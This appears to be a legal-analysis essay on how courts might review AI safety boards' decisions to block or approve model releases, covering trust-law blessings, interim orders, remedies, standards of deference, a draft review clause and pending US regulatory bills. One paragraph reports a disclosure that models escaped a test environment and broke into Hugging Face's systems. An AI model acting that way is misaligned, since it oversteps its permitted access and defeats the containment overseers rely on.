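Trustees who have decided on a momentous step can ask a judge to approve it before they take it, under a procedure named after the English case *Public Trustee v Cooper*. The judge checks that the trustees have the power to take the step, reached the decision honestly, had no conflict of interest that tainted it, and chose something reasonable trustees could choose, but not whether it was the best choice. Approval protects the trustees from later claims, provided they told the judge everything relevant.

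The trustees in *A v C* used this procedure for their plan to divide the family's fortune. The protectors opposed the application, arguing that more work on the plan would waste money because they were likely to refuse it. The Bermuda judge approved it anyway, but under the wider role such approval does not stop the protectors from refusing.

A protector who refuses such a plan might now want a court to approve the refusal. Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse?* (2026) expects few such applications, because a veto is seldom momentous in its own right and the trustee would probably contest the case, with some risk of legal costs and reputational harm for the protector. Protectors do use the procedure for other decisions. In 2026 a Guernsey court approved one protector's plan to replace a trustee with a British one, even though the change would expose the trusts to UK tax.

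A refusal that costs a developer $1.3 billion would more easily count as momentous. The model would stay unreleased while a judge considered the board's application for approval, so the board would lose little by applying. Approval would also show staff and investors that the board's members had done their job. The developer would certainly oppose the application, though, and a board that exists only by contract may have no right to use a procedure meant for trustees. The board could ask for a declaration instead, but American courts generally give one only when there is a real dispute.

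Mishcon de Reya predicts that protectors will more often consent on condition that the trustee gets the court's approval. A safety board should be wary of copying this practice. The court's approval would show that a reasonable board could have consented, not that the model is safe, and board members might treat it as a substitute for their own judgement.

Advance review is most useful for questions about the charter itself. In January 2021, the trustees in *A v C* asked what the protectors' role was, and they got a final answer in March 2026. Delaying a release for that long would cost the developer about $27 billion. If a board and a developer disagree about a clause, they should ask a court to interpret it before any model's release depends on the answer.

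### Orders while the case is pending

A case over a release may depend on whether the judge grants an interim order before the trial. An American judge normally considers how likely the applicant is to win, whether the applicant faces harm that money can't repair, which side would suffer more from a wrong order, and what the public interest requires.

Musk asked for such an order to stop OpenAI's conversion. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused because whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. If the donations had created a trust, she said, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", according to Fortune (2025). She offered a fast trial instead, but it took place more than a year later, after OpenAI had completed its restructuring.

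In the example, the developer would probably fail if it asked the court to let it release the model before trial. The developer can calculate its loss from waiting in dollars, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so an order allowing the release would in effect decide the case. The developer should ask for a quick trial instead.

An enforcer trying to stop an unauthorised release has the better case on irreparable harm, but may have to post security, a sum that compensates the developer if the order was wrong. For a thirteen-week delay, the developer might demand $1.3 billion. In the charter, the company can agree in advance that an unauthorised release causes irreparable harm and promise not to ask for security. Neither term binds judges, but Delaware courts have often given weight to agreements about irreparable harm.

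### What a judge can order

If a judge sets aside a refusal, the developer still has no consent. In the example, removing the conflicted member's vote leaves two votes for release and two against, so release is still one vote short of the three the charter requires. The useful remedy is to order the body to decide again by a deadline, with an alternate in the conflicted member's seat. Waiting fourteen days would cost the developer another $200 million, but the new vote would come from people with no stake in a rival.

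Setting aside a consent has more immediate effect, because the developer loses its permission and a judge can order it to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Such an order cannot recall weights that are already public.

A court can also remove members, and make them repay improper profits or pay damages. Five people could never repay $1.3 billion, so large claims for damages mainly scare members and bias their votes. Removal is appropriate for dishonesty or persistent neglect. It does not correct the decision itself, so anyone who wants a different result must also ask for a new vote. Musk asked for several remedies at once: hundreds of billions of dollars, Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

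It is unsettled whether a judge can break a deadlock when neither side has done anything wrong. Birt left the question open in *Piedmont*, but noted that courts can already do this for trustees who must act unanimously but cannot agree. He thought a similar power over a trustee and a protector "may be arguable".

The comparison is doubtful on Birt's own reasoning. Trustees who must agree share a single power, so when they deadlock, no one is exercising it. Birt held that a protector decides separately whether to consent, so a refusal is a completed use of the protector's power. A judge who broke the deadlock would also remove something that, according to Briggs and Richards, the settlor chose. But courts have a general power to keep trusts working, and a settlor who wanted a check may not have wanted the trust to collapse. The order in *Lehtimäki* depended on charity law, so it is little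 help to a commercial developer.

A safety board's charter should state whether a court may give consent in the board's place. Usually the charter should forbid this, because otherwise the developer has a reason to reject every compromise and wait for a judge to decide.

### Secret tests and judges who are not engineers

A court can't review a refusal without knowing the reasons for it, and those reasons may describe how to misuse the model. After its private hearing in *A v C*, the Privy Council published a judgment that left out identifying facts. Courts could handle disputes about AI safety the same way. The board should put its general reasons in one document and the dangerous details in a sealed annex. A judge could then publish the first and restrict the second to lawyers and experts who have signed confidentiality undertakings. Private arbitration would keep more information secret,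 but it would also hide the board's mistakes from the public.

Too much secrecy makes review impossible. Under the agreement described by Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. If the trustees challenge this in court, they may need the withheld document as evidence to win.

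OpenAI's committee is even harder to review from outside. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know whether the committee played any role in the events. To show that the committee ignored a warning, someone would first have to establish that it received one.

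Lawsuits can reveal some of this even when they fail. At the Musk trial, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its questions had caused other delays. The judge's January order quotes private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017, including his question about what would "take me to $1B". Board members should assume that a judge may read what they write about a vote.

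Judges often know little about AI, but many disputes don't require them to judge a model's safety. A court can decide whether a member owned shares, or whether the board opened a file, as an ordinary question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers did not want the Musk trial to become a debate over AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Judges without technical knowledge will find it harder to decide whether a decision was irrational, because they have to know what a competent evaluator could believe. Federal judges can appoint their own expert, and a charter can provide for the parties to agree on a list of candidates before any dispute begins.

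### How closely should a judge look?

The case for deference is that the founder chose the board, rather than the judge, for its judgement. Suppose that 10 of every 100 refusals are mistaken, and that a judge deciding the same questions afresh would get 30 wrong. If the judge's decisions replace the board's, 30 will be wrong, however good the board was. A deferential judge who corrects 3 of the 10 mistakes and wrongly overturns 1 of the 90 sound refusals leaves 8 wrong. Deference also discourages the developer from suing over every refusal.

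The same arithmetic supports closer review of a bad board. If the members are captured and 40 of their 100 decisions are wrong, a judge who would get 30 wrong makes fewer mistakes. Deferential review may also miss capture, because a captured board with good lawyers can produce tidy minutes and plausible reasons. And because a harmful release may be impossible to reverse, the usual assumption that an honest mistake can be left alone is less safe.

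Courts can defer heavily to directors. In Delaware, informed and disinterested directors of public benefit corporations lose this protection only for waste, which Morrison Foerster describes as a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would enter into it.

A charter can make how closely a court reviews a decision depend on how the board reached it. A judge would defer to a board that had no conflicts, considered the evidence and recorded its reasons. If the board failed to meet any of these conditions, it would have to show that a properly run board could have reached the same decision. A founder who fears irreversible harm could write the charter so that courts apply the stricter test more readily to consents than to refusals.

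A review clause might read:

> The Company or the Enforcer may ask the Court to review a decision of the Board. The Court may set the decision aside for bad faith, improper purpose, an unapproved conflict, a failure to consider material evidence, or irrationality, but not because the Court would have decided differently. If a Member had an unapproved conflict, or the Board gave no written reasons, those defending the decision must show that a properly run Board could have made it. A challenge to a refusal must begin within 14 days, and a challenge to a consent within three years of discovering the fault. The Court may order the Board to decide again by a set date but may not consent in its place. A refusal remains in force during the review. Consent is void if the Company withheld or misstated material evidence. The Company agrees that a release without consent causes irreparable harm and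 shall not ask the Enforcer for security.

The charter also has to identify the court. Anthropic's trust has an extra trustee in Delaware with narrow administrative powers. Morley and colleagues say this trustee is there to ensure that Delaware courts have jurisdiction and Delaware law applies.

### When the state holds the veto

A regulator that can block a model gets its power from a statute, and administrative law governs how it uses that power. The regulator serves the aims set by the legislature, so a judge looks to the statute rather than a founder's charter. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's final decision if the agency broke the law, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. Judges usually assess the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, and send a faulty decision back to the agency.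 They can also order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably.

These grounds resemble the ones for fiduciaries, but two differences matter to a developer. If a regulator wrongly but honestly delays a model, the developer generally cannot recover the $1.3 billion from the government. And since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges have interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency's reading, though they still give weight to its technical findings.

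People who fear a release are in a weaker position. A federal court will hear them only if they face a concrete injury of their own, and a small risk that everybody shares may not count. The Supreme Court has also held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. That case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), was brought by prisoners sentenced to death who wanted the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs in executions. If a statute merely allows a regulator to block a model, courts may therefore be unable to review the regulator's failure to block it. But if the statute requires approval before every release, the approval is a decision that someone with standing can challenge.

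That difference matters for the three main proposals in Congress, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes. None had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Unless Congress writes special rules, courts would review the regulator's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act.

| Proposal | Main feature for review | What a developer could challenge | What others could challenge |
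|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | A decision to block | Probably not a failure to block |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval required before an advanced model's release | A refusal or an unreasonable delay | An approval, if they have standing |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability to third parties | A decision to block, or a limit on capabilities | Probably not a failure to block, but injured people could sue the developer |

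Without binding standards, a judge reviewing a block under the FRONTIER Act would have less basis for assessing it, though the developer could still challenge the regulator's reasons or its reading of the statute. The MONITOR Act comes closest to a protector's veto, since nothing can proceed until the regulator consents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a court could examine a harmful release even if no one could challenge the regulator for allowing it. Most of that draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

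None of the three would override stronger state laws. A developer could win its case against the federal regulator and still need a state's permission, or its own safety board's consent, before releasing the model.
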